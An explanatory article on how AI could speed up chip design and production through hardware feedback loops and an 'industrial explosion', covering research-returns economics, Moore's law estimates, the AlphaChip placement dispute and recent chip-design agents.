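# How AI could speed up chip making and physical industry: hardware feedback loops and the industrial explosion

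## What the feedback loops are

In an AI feedback loop, AI helps make the next AI better or more plentiful. The most familiar loop is in software, where AI systems write code and run experiments for the companies that train their successors. But AI also depends on chips, the factories that make them, and electricity. If AI and robots come to do the work of producing these too, there could also be feedback loops in hardware and eventually in physical industry as a whole.

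*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a feedback loop as a system whose outputs today become inputs tomorrow, and adds that most technologies arguably have one. Better computer chips, for instance, have long powered the tools engineers use to design the next chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the same example in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and suggest that what may be new is how much of the work AI would do. An AI that replaced a chip designer would create a much tighter loop than a faster computer that helps one.

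### From Good's machine to three loops

Most accounts start with the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

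Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that the explosion may not happen if each new idea is harder to find than the last or if some other input limits the loop. Good's argument also moves quickly from a design to a working machine. A few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had imagined teaching a machine its own construction and then asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine", but someone would still have to make the parts for it.

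Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around the turn of the century wrote equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the repeated doubling, over decades, of the number of transistors on a chip. Much of the recent modelling instead holds hardware fixed and includes only software improvements.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) splits Good's single process into three loops according to what AI improves. This division, now the most useful one, comes from Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI.

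In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods of the next AI, using the chips that already exist. A few thousand researchers and engineers at the leading AI companies now direct this work, with a great deal of help from AI. With full automation, AI would do the entire technical staff's work, including tuning models after the main training run and developing techniques that let them use more computation when answering. Improvements feed back almost immediately because the company can use the improved system to develop its successor.

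In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work that makes each new chip better. The people who do this work now are employed by Nvidia, which designs most AI chips; TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them; ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest patterns; and many other firms. AI would take over this work, and the same number of factories would produce chips that perform more calculations per second. With more computation, developers can train more capable models and run more copies of a given model in parallel. Both add to the research labour available for the next chip.

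The chip production loop would increase the number of chips. Today, people mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the fabs, which are factories that make semiconductor chips on silicon wafers. In this loop, robots directed by AI would do all of that work. More fabs would make more chips, developers would use those chips to train and run better AI, and that AI would design better robots for the next round of building.

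Quality and quantity overlap a little, because research that improves the manufacturing process can also let an existing fab produce more chips. Davidson and colleagues call the choice of three loops natural but somewhat arbitrary, and one could reasonably separate chip design from the slower research that goes into ASML's machines.

A looser version of the hardware loop works through reinvested profit. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human professional. The chip might earn $20 an hour, or even $200. Its owner could spend the profit on more chips, which would earn more profit. This loop could start long before robots work well, because people could build and staff every fab. The article reports that leading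 AI companies have multiplied their computing power by 3 to 4 each year and their revenue by 4 to 5. These figures are consistent with the loop, but they don't establish that the extra chips caused the extra revenue.

All these gains can be measured as increases in effective compute, which is the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. Suppose a company runs 1,000 chips. Better software gets the same result from a third of the computation, a new design makes each chip 1.5 times as fast, and new fabs let the company double its number of chips. Its effective compute is now 9 times as large (3 × 1.5 × 2), equivalent to 9,000 of the old chips running the old software. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, in recent years, a jump in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 has taken about a thousandfold increase (three orders of magnitude) in effective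 compute. This pattern may not hold for future models.

### Making an AI chip

Both hardware loops act on a long chain of work, and it helps to follow one chip along it.

Chip making starts with design. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, which owns no chip factories, use a specialised programming language to describe what the chip must do. Software turns the description into a layout of tens of billions of transistors or more, the tiny switches that do the calculating. Because a mistake is very expensive to correct after manufacture, teams spend months checking the design in simulation. They then send the finished layout to the manufacturer, and a specialist shop copies it onto masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip.

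The fab starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a thin film, print a pattern on it, etch away the unwanted material, fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, and polish the surface flat for the next layer. An advanced wafer passes through many hundreds of these steps over several months.

Lithography is the printing step in that cycle. A machine projects the mask's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths of light allow finer lines. Fabs print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and requires machines that only ASML makes.

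AI processors need data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so they use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this memory, in separate fabs from the processors. A packaging plant then cuts the processor wafer into chips and mounts each one beside several memory stacks on a shared base with very dense wiring. If memory or packaging capacity runs short, finished processors sit unused.

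Server makers then fit the packages into boards and racks, and a data center operator installs the racks with cooling equipment and the network cables that let thousands of chips work on one training run. Finally, the data center needs power from the grid or on-site generators. Davidson and colleagues' central example of the chip production loop runs from mining to operating the fab, but a chip adds no compute until it has a building and electricity. Since every step must keep pace with the others, AI that speeds up only one may just move the bottleneck to the next.

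### Lags and the order of automation

Each loop takes time to complete one cycle. Ord calls this the generation time and argues that models of AI progress have neglected it. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate it for each loop.

The main delay in the software loop is training a new model, which takes about three months. Chan and colleagues put current training runs at three months or more. Improvements that developers add after the main training run take much less time, so part of the loop can run faster than this.

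The chip technology loop has two delays. Manufacturers need months to bring a new technique into a working fab, and then they have to print the chips. A fab can begin printing a new design within weeks, but a few thousand better chips add little to the millions that already exist, so the second delay is the time it takes to print as many chips as there are now. Davidson and colleagues estimate it from Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about every 12 months. If sales double each year, the coming year's output roughly equals everything sold before. The estimate is no more precise than "many months," because revenue also rises when Nvidia charges more per chip, and because a developer who wanted the new chips for one large training run could get enough of them sooner by claiming a bigger share.

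For chip production, the delay comes from building new fabs, which takes years. Its length depends on how far back in the supply chain the automation happens. Automating the final assembly of a fab from ready-made equipment would raise chip production sooner than automating the factories that make the equipment, or the factories that supply those. All the figures describe current practice, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to shorten the delays as it improves.

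They expect automation to arrive in the same order, first in software, then in chip technology, and then in chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can generate the training data themselves and watch their own employees do the job. The short lag in software is a further incentive, because a company that wants faster progress will look first at the work that produces results soonest.

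Like software research, chip research is mostly thinking, but senior engineers pass much of the skill to junior ones inside firms that are not AI companies, so there is little written material to train AI on. The tasks also vary more, and checking an answer often requires a physical experiment rather than running a program. Chip production adds a wide range of manual work in mines, on building sites and in clean rooms, and robotics has advanced more slowly than the rest of AI.

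There is evidence for the start of this sequence. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that the share of its research and development work that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. These figures are self-reported and cover only software. The rest of the order is inferred from the nature of the tasks. That inference seems sound for chip production, where the need for capable robots is hard to avoid. The gap between software and chip technology is less certain, since some chip design closely resembles programming and could follow soon after.

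The loops would also overlap. Software research could continue after AI begins to design chips, and new chips would allow new software improvements, because programmers can adapt their methods to what the hardware does well.

### The industrial explosion

Robots that can build a fab can presumably build other things. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, extends the feedback loop to physical production in general, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, which then do the same. An industrial explosion is the rapid and possibly accelerating growth in physical output that could follow once machines can make more machines without human labour.

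Forethought envisions a system of factories and machines, many of them not humanoid, that together can produce every part of the system. The phrase "self-replicating robots" is misleading because no single robot would need to copy itself. The note divides the process into three stages, and the first still relies on human workers directed by AI.

An economy with twice as many workers, tools and factories can produce about twice as much. Today, as 80,000 Hours explains, a business can reinvest its output in tools and factories but cannot manufacture workers, so each additional machine has fewer workers to run it and adds less than the one before. Robots that can do workers' jobs would remove this limit, because businesses could manufacture them too.

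The chip production loop is narrower than an industrial explosion. It produces only chips, and its gains feed back through better AI. An industrial explosion would cover everything that people or machines make, including steel, vehicles, housing and power plants. It would feed itself even if AI stopped improving, because new machines would build more machines. It would also help AI by supplying energy and chips. For example, a robot-run plant that makes electrical transformers is outside the chip industry, but where data centers are short of power, its output could increase usable compute more than another fab would.

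The two loops share a lot of equipment. An automated chip industry that included everything back to mining would already contain many of the machines that a wider industrial expansion needs. But either loop could go ahead without the other, at least for a time. Governments might favour fabs over other construction, or robots might be able to work in warehouses and on solar farms well before they can work in clean rooms.

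The usual measure of this kind of growth is the doubling time, which is 0.693/g years at a continuous growth rate of g per year. A stock of 1,000 robots growing continuously at 35% a year doubles about every two years, reaching roughly 2,000 robots after two years, 4,000 after four and 8,000 after six. This growth is exponential because the doubling time stays the same as the stock grows. Growth accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter. For the loops that run on research, whether this happens depends largely on the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times a technology's performance doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

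## Returns to research and when a loop accelerates

Better chips make AI labour more plentiful, but each improvement also uses up one of the easier ideas. A loop speeds up if the first effect is stronger than the second. Economists usually compare the two with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the economy as a whole.

Let A be the performance of chips and S the research effort that goes into them, such as the number of researchers. Leaving out a constant that sets the units:

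growth rate of A = S^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If it is lower, they produce less than twice the growth because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, for example, the same researchers produce half as much growth once chips are four times as good.

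### The condition for acceleration

Suppose first that people do the research and their number grows by a steady percentage each year. Chip performance then settles into steady growth too, at the rate where the rise in S^λ cancels the fall in A^(−β). At that rate, λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of performance, so performance grows λ/β times as fast as effort. This ratio is the returns parameter, r. If r is 3 and effort doubles every 12 years, performance doubles every four years. Cumulative effort grows as fast as yearly effort on such a path, so r is also the number of times performance doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

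Suppose that AI running on the chips does the research, and that chips twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers. S then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as chips improve. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, although progress never stops.

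The table follows three doublings in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Chip performance | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| From 2 to 4 | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| From 4 to 8 | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |

With r = 2, each doubling requires about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available, so it takes about 0.7 times as long. With r = 0.5, each doubling requires four times as much research, so it takes twice as long even with twice as many researchers. If the first doubling takes a year, an eightfold improvement takes a little over two years with r = 2 and seven years with r = 0.5.

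While r determines whether growth speeds up, the gap between λ and β determines how sharply. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2, but the three doublings take 12, 10 and 8.5 months. (The letter can cause confusion here, because Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β. That quantity also has its threshold at 1, but its other values mean something different.)

### The research behind Moore's law

The best-known evidence on r for chips comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured research output by Moore's law, assuming that the number of transistors on a chip had doubled every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. To measure research input, they collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world, including early leaders such as Fairchild. Where a firm also did other kinds of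 research, they could use its patents to estimate the semiconductor share. They divided the spending by the average income of college-educated men in the United States to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

Between 1971 and 2014 this measure of effort rose 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year. Because chips improved no faster at the end than at the start, growth per researcher must have fallen 18-fold, halving about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the 2020 journal version.

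To find β, they set λ to 1 and divided the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in transistor numbers. That gives 7/35, or 0.2, so r is about 5.

The same data can show ideas getting 18 times harder to find and also imply five doublings of performance for each doubling of effort. The two findings are consistent because the 18-fold figure is the extra effort needed for the same percentage gain, and that gain now starts from a far higher level. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes a chip about three million times as dense, so the industry got more than 21 doublings of density from about four doublings of effort. If the supply of researchers had grown in proportion to chip density, there would have been three million times as many of them, when only 18 times as many were needed to keep density doubling at the same rate.

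A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* made much the same point with slightly different figures. They saw no reason to be surprised that the next doubling took 25 times as many researchers, since chips had become 32 million times as dense as in 1970. They also doubted that exponential growth should always be the benchmark just because it is easy to write down.

Research productivity fell quickly in semiconductors mainly because the industry expanded its research so quickly. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the US economy as a whole fell by about 5% a year, while overall productivity grew by only 1.5% a year. This makes β more than 3 and r about 0.3 for the whole economy. Chip research has had unusually high returns by comparison, even though each further improvement takes more research.

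The estimate of 5 for r holds up under several changes to the data. Research effort grew by 4.8% a year on the narrowest industry-wide count of spending, which would put r at about 7, and by 7.6% on the broadest, which would put it at about 4.6. Changing λ doesn't affect r, because r is one growth rate divided by another. Bloom and colleagues tried a λ of 3/4 and found a slower fall in research productivity, which lowers β in the same proportion as λ.

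Ideas borrowed from other fields are a bigger problem. Bloom and colleagues note that progress in an unrelated branch of materials science might improve chips without appearing in the industry's research spending. This doesn't weaken their conclusion that research productivity is falling, since outside help would make chip researchers look more productive than they are. But it means the estimate of r could be too high for an AI feedback loop. If AI expanded chip research but not the fields that chip research borrows from, each doubling of effort might achieve less than it did in the past.

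### How much of the research AI can do

An r of 5 covers everything research money buys, including test wafers, measuring equipment and time on production machines. In the chip technology loop, AI supplies only the thinking. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) assumes that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, so it reduces r from 5 to 3.

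This reduction is correct if 1% more thinking, with the same laboratories, adds 0.6% to total research effort. If AI labour is proportional to A, S then rises in proportion to A^0.6, and growth speeds up only if 0.6 × r is above 1. The 0.6 is thinking's share of the research inputs, and a different share would replace it in this condition. If r is 5, growth can still accelerate as long as thinking makes up more than one fifth of the inputs.

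That is a wide margin, but the formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Engineers can't learn how many defects a new process will cause without running wafers through it. If every new idea needed its own test, more AI would add nothing once the test lines were full. According to the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), how much AI can speed up a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of such bottlenecks. The 60% figure covers only the first of these, and it is an assumption rather than a measurement. At a 60% share, 100 times as much thinking has the same effect as increasing the whole research budget 16-fold, but at 20% it has the effect of only a 2.5-fold increase.

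Davidson and colleagues then double r from 3 to 6 because better chips let developers train a more capable model as well as run more copies of it. They lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and then lower it again, by an amount they don't specify, because some experts believe that current chip technology is near its limits. They conclude that r is still "comfortably above 1".

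The doubling is the weakest step, because it counts better researchers as a larger number of ordinary ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models of AI research that do this. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of work it does on them per unit of computation. More chips increase the amount of work, but they widen the range of tasks only if larger training runs produce the missing skills. Without the doubling, the same adjustments would leave r at about 2 before any allowance for physical limits.

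Adding researchers may also help less when there are already very many of them, or when they are added quickly. Standard models assume that each doubling of researchers helps by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because people can divide research into only so many useful tasks at once, though it says automated research would still probably produce a technological explosion. The chip industry took 43 years to increase its research effort 18-fold, whereas automation might do so within a few years and then continue. Bloom and colleagues expected more duplication if an industry tried to double its research within a year than if it expanded gradually. A falling λ would weaken the loop just as AI labour became abundant.

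### Slower scaling and newer estimates

The estimate of 5 also depends on transistor numbers doubling every two years. If they doubled every four years while research effort kept growing at 6.8% a year, r would be about 2.6, or about 1.5 after the reduction for thinking, which would still leave room for acceleration. If doubling took about six years, the reduced figure would fall to 1, which is too low for the loop to accelerate.

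Transistor numbers are only a rough guide to how useful a chip is for AI. Designers can make a chip better at AI calculations without adding transistors, and more transistors don't help much if memory can't supply data fast enough. Davidson and colleagues' starting value of 5 instead refers to FLOP (arithmetic operations) per dollar, which reflects energy savings and cheaper manufacturing as well as faster chips.

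Calculations per dollar suits a company with a fixed budget better than it suits the chip technology loop, which holds the number of factories fixed. In that loop, the most important gain is in how many calculations the chips from each factory can perform. A cheaper chip that is no faster adds nothing if the factories are already full. If electricity is scarce, calculations per unit of energy matter more than either measure. Some of the fall in cost also comes from production experience (Wright's law), so crediting all of it to research makes r too high. The two estimates of 5 therefore measure different things, and their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

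More recent papers have improved the models more than the measurements. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the help that research fields give each other and the extra research that a richer economy can pay for. In its simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of other research leads to infinite growth within six years. A chip loop too weak to produce such a result alone could still contribute to it, because returns from several loops add up.

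*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) replaces r with the ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which research gets harder. Growth amplifies itself when this ratio is above 1. In the paper's model, if organisations share improvements, the ratio for the whole field can exceed 1 even when no single organisation's does. The model is of AI research, but the result could also matter for chips, since Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each depend on advances made by the others.

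None of this settles the current value of r for hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* leaves two tasks to future work: adding hardware research to its model, and measuring returns when growth is not steady. The second is especially important because all the evidence from Moore's law comes from decades of steady growth, which sudden automation would end. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) also warns that such estimates can be very unreliable, partly because research inputs and outputs tend to rise together. Moore's law is an extreme case because both rose smoothly for 43 years, which provides little more than one observation.

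In the past, r for chip research as a whole was quite likely well above 1. For thinking alone, with today's harder problems, a value between 1 and 4 seems reasonable, though it could be below 1 if experiments are a strict bottleneck.

### Why a delay prevents infinite growth

In the example with r = 2, the doublings took 12, 8.5 and 6 months. If they kept shrinking by the same factor, infinitely many would fit into the first 41 months, and the equation would give infinite performance at that point, which is called a finite-time singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since a physical limit would intervene. He also shows that the prediction depends on assuming that each improvement starts contributing to the next one immediately.

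In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, AI does all the work behind Moore's law, and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years there have been infinitely many doublings. The loop accelerates this way only if every part of the cycle gets shorter along with the thinking, including the time to manufacture new chips.

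In a variant of the earlier example with r = 2, new chips arrive only once a year, and each batch contains all the improvements that AI made using the previous batch. Starting from 1, performance reaches about 13 after four years, 190 after six and 42,000 after eight. Growth still accelerates, and performance rises 25-fold in the eighth year alone. But performance is finite at every date, including the 41-month point where it became infinite in the version without delay.

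Ord proves that a feedback loop with any fixed delay can't produce a singularity, meaning growth to infinity in a finite time, however large the gain in each cycle. Only finitely many cycles can finish before a given date, and each adds a finite amount. A singularity requires the generation time, the time for one full cycle, to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. Halving it every cycle would be enough. The gains can then even get smaller from cycle to cycle, as long as their total has no upper limit.

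The doubling time can fall while the generation time stays the same. In the yearly example, the doubling time fell below three months by the eighth year, but each generation still took 12 months. A falling doubling time is therefore evidence of accelerating growth, but it doesn't show that a singularity is coming. A measured r above 1 doesn't show that either, because it describes returns only over the range researchers have observed.

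The generation time for hardware could fall a long way without approaching zero. Ord cites designing a successor to EUV lithography as a cycle that takes decades. He thinks AI could shorten such cycles substantially, but he expects each kind to have some minimum length. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly finds that the length of the development cycle becomes the main limit once research is fast enough. If the cycle reaches its minimum and each cycle then improves performance by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. For example, if the chip industry could complete a cycle in three months but no faster, and each cycle doubled performance, chips would improve 16-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold under Moore's law.

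## AI in chip design

Design is the easiest part of the hardware cycle to apply AI to, because much of it resembles programming. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA dominate the market for software that takes a chip from a written specification to a layout a fab can manufacture. All three now offer AI agents, which use a language model to run the older design tools, read the results and decide what to try next.

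It is hard to tell how much time these agents save. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, all the speed figures come from vendors or their customers, and often measure different things. The only evaluator Synopsys named in July 2026 was the chip company AMD, which gave an endorsement but no analysis.

### What AI does at each stage

A chip project starts with the architecture, which sets what the chip should compute, how much memory it needs and how its parts connect. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that human engineers still make these decisions. They have to guess which AI models people will be running when the chip arrives, often years later. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that an automated search could compare thousands of candidate designs in weeks rather than months or years, letting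 architects fit the chip to current models. The paper doesn't measure this speedup.

Language models are well suited to the next stage, writing the code that describes the circuits. Google has used one to improve its own AI chips, the tensor processing units (TPUs). Its AlphaEvolve system, introduced in 2025, needs a starting program, instructions from an expert and an automatic way to score results. A language model proposes changes to the code, the system compiles and scores each version, and the best correct versions become the starting points for the next round (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

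Google DeepMind (2026) reports that one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs was counterintuitive but so efficient that engineers built it into the next generation of TPUs. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for which data to drop from a small, fast memory when it fills up, work that had taken people months. Both claims come from Google. They show a small but complete turn of the chip technology loop, since a model that runs on Google's chips improved a later chip. But the method depends on an automatic score, which is much easier to write for a single circuit than for a whole architecture.

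In the next step, verification, agents write the programs that feed test inputs to a simulated chip and check the outputs. The simulators are conventional software, so a language model's mistake has a good chance of being caught. *A3D* (2026), a system for designing specialised processors, also assigns a second agent to check each agent's work, because language models invent facts and stop before finishing a task.

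Cadence makes the boldest claim about this stage. Evertiq's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (2026) reports the company's claim that its ChipStack agent has reached "Level-5 autonomy" in design and verification. A Cadence director was more modest, telling Tom's Hardware that it was "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and that most of the technology was at Level 4. Each vendor defines its own levels, so Cadence's mean little outside the company.

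In physical layout, software decides where every component goes and how the wires run between them. AI has a longer history here, and Tom's Hardware notes that by 2024 Cadence and Synopsys each claimed that hundreds of finished designs had used its AI tools. In September 2026, the chairman of Empyrean, another design software company, said an agent had cut one layout task from four weeks to one.

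The last step is tape-out, when the design team approves the layout and sends it to the manufacturer. People still give that approval. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes a set of seven agents whose work extends past tape-out to preparing the mask patterns and simulating the manufacturing process. Synopsys plans to make the agents generally available by the end of 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well AI does this work.

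### The AlphaChip dispute

Outside researchers have tested AI most thoroughly on one task within physical layout, the placement of macros. A chip contains dozens of blocks, and each block contains some of these large components, mostly memories, among a great many tiny logic gates. Engineers position the macros before they place the gates and wires. Bad positions lead to longer wires, which slow the chip and waste power.

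*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) claimed that AI could produce a layout for a block of a chip in under six hours and match or beat human engineers on all key measures. Google later named the system AlphaChip. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. It places the macros one at a time on a grid, and a conventional method then places the gates in clusters. The score is higher when the estimated wire length is shorter and the layout is less crowded. AlphaChip trained on 20 other blocks for 48 hours before spending up to six hours on each new one.

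The paper compared AlphaChip's layouts of five TPU blocks with layouts by engineers. In all five, the slowest signal missed its deadline by less in AlphaChip's layout than in the engineers' layout. AlphaChip's layouts used less power for three blocks and slightly more for the other two, an average saving of about 3%. Google kept the blocks secret, so nobody outside the company could repeat the comparison.

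The first doubts about AlphaChip came from a second team at Google, which found that simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, beat it. Annealing starts with a complete layout and keeps moving and swapping components, sometimes accepting a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Google refused to let the team publish, saying the experiments didn't support the conclusions. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, which had rebuilt missing parts of Google's public code, reported that annealing and commercial software both did better than AlphaChip on public designs. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, combined the two studies and concluded that AlphaChip also did worse than human designers. He also pointed out that the six-hour figure left out practice time and that Google had never broken down how long its engineers took.

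Three of AlphaChip's creators replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). They said the San Diego group had skipped the practice stage, and compared this to judging a Go program that had never seen a game. They also said the group had used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and chosen much older manufacturing technologies than those used in a modern TPU.

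These objections were reasonable, and the San Diego group reran its tests to address them in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised in 2025). The group used the model Google had released, which was already trained on 20 TPU blocks, allowed twice the recommended training, and added tests in 7-nanometre technology. It still used half as many experience-gathering processes as Google had, but it cites Google's own research as evidence that this slows training without making the layouts worse.

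The new tests covered three designs in each of three manufacturing technologies. Annealing produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases and scored better on AlphaChip's own metric in six. AlphaChip had fewer timing problems than annealing in six cases. On the two larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases and took under 12 hours per design. For one design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900, and Cadence's commercial software fewer than three.

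Pre-training did help in one case. On a block with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch but succeeded when it started from Google's trained model. Simulated annealing still found a better layout in a small fraction of the time.

Cheng and colleagues also found that AlphaChip's score is a poor guide to the finished chip. Ranking layouts by score agreed only weakly with ranking them by power (0.32) and hardly at all with ranking them by their slowest signal (0.05), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Goldie and colleagues accept that the link is weak but consider this normal in machine learning, where language models, for example, learn by guessing the next word.

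Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is an internal blind comparison from 2020, in which its engineers ranked layouts for 20 TPU blocks without knowing where they came from. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with ties on the remaining blocks. Goldie and colleagues say that software licences prevent them from publishing the details. They also report that successive TPUs used more AlphaChip layouts, with 10 in the v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips.

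Few of the people involved were neutral. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and according to Goldie and colleagues, he did not disclose that he had co-written one of the two studies he was reviewing. Kahng was the senior author of a program that the *Nature* paper claimed to beat. Goldie and colleagues were defending their own work. Markov also repeated allegations of fraud from a lawsuit by a researcher whom Google had fired. Goldie and colleagues deny the allegations and cite a court filing according to which the researcher admitted having no evidence. *Nature* put a warning on the paper in September 2023 while it investigated. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors.

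Both sides accept that Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in TPUs and that the score is only loosely related to the quality of the chip. They disagree about whether the layouts are better than the best alternatives. Google had little reason to put bad layouts into such valuable chips, so AlphaChip is probably useful to its TPU team. But older methods did better in the public tests, and as of November 2025 Cheng and colleagues knew of no one outside Google who had published a reproduction of the original claims.

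The dispute doesn't matter much for the chip technology loop, because better macro placement can save engineers time but can't come close to doubling a chip's performance. Even by Google's figures, the average power saving was about 3%. In one of the San Diego tests, Cadence's layout had 34% less wiring than AlphaChip's but used only 5% less power.

### Agents that design whole chips

The newest agents try to design the entire chip. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report that their company's agent turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a working processor in 12 hours, without human help. The processor uses RISC-V, a free and open standard, and is about as fast as a low-end Intel chip from 2011.

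The processor was shown to work only in simulation. Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that the company, Verkor, had not manufactured it and had laid it out with an academic design kit that only imitates a 7-nanometre process. Critics also suspected that the underlying language models had seen open RISC-V designs in training. Verkor's follow-up paper, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), repeats this objection and admits that the first version reasoned poorly about architecture and timing and needed a very precise specification. The new version took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running AI models. An accelerator is closer to what the chip technology loop needs and probably harder to copy from a public example, but the evidence again comes from Verkor.

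In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), researchers tested their agents' processor on an FPGA, a physical chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The agents wrote, analysed and checked the code. A person set the goals at each stage, suggested the main architectural ideas, approved the work and decided when to stop. Agents have also begun designing analog circuits, which handle continuous signals. In *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (2026), one agent used published papers to make predictions about the circuit and specified the test that would refute each one. Other agents ran the simulations and drew the layout.

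Developers choose which of these demonstrations to publish, so a fixed set of problems should better show what agents can do reliably. Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released one in 2026. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%. The test is not neutral, because ChipAgents sells design agents and its chief executive said the company had raised the difficulty. Still, an agent that can finish one simple processor in 12 hours may fail most problems in a hard set.

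Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese investment commentary, says AI is shortening chip design from 18–24 months to less than a year. Its main example is Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models that OpenAI and Broadcom took to tape-out in about nine months. Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the time saved was due to AI.

Former members of the AlphaChip team founded Ricursive, which investors valued at $4 billion after its first major funding round. Architect Labs claimed in August 2026 that AI had done almost all the work on one of its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* covers another start-up's claim to have cut design time from months to days.

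Huxiu identifies the shortage of training data outside chip companies as the main obstacle. A start-up that sells design agents can learn from its customers' projects, but established companies have less reason to share data with one that designs its own chips, because it looks like a competitor. OpenAI has instead teamed up with Synopsys to build a specialised model.

### From a finished design to chips in use

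After tape-out, mask making and wafer processing still take months. Engineers then test the first chips and qualify the product, partly by running samples hot and under heavy load for long periods to see whether they fail early. AI can plan these tests and interpret the results, but it can't eliminate the time the chips need to age.

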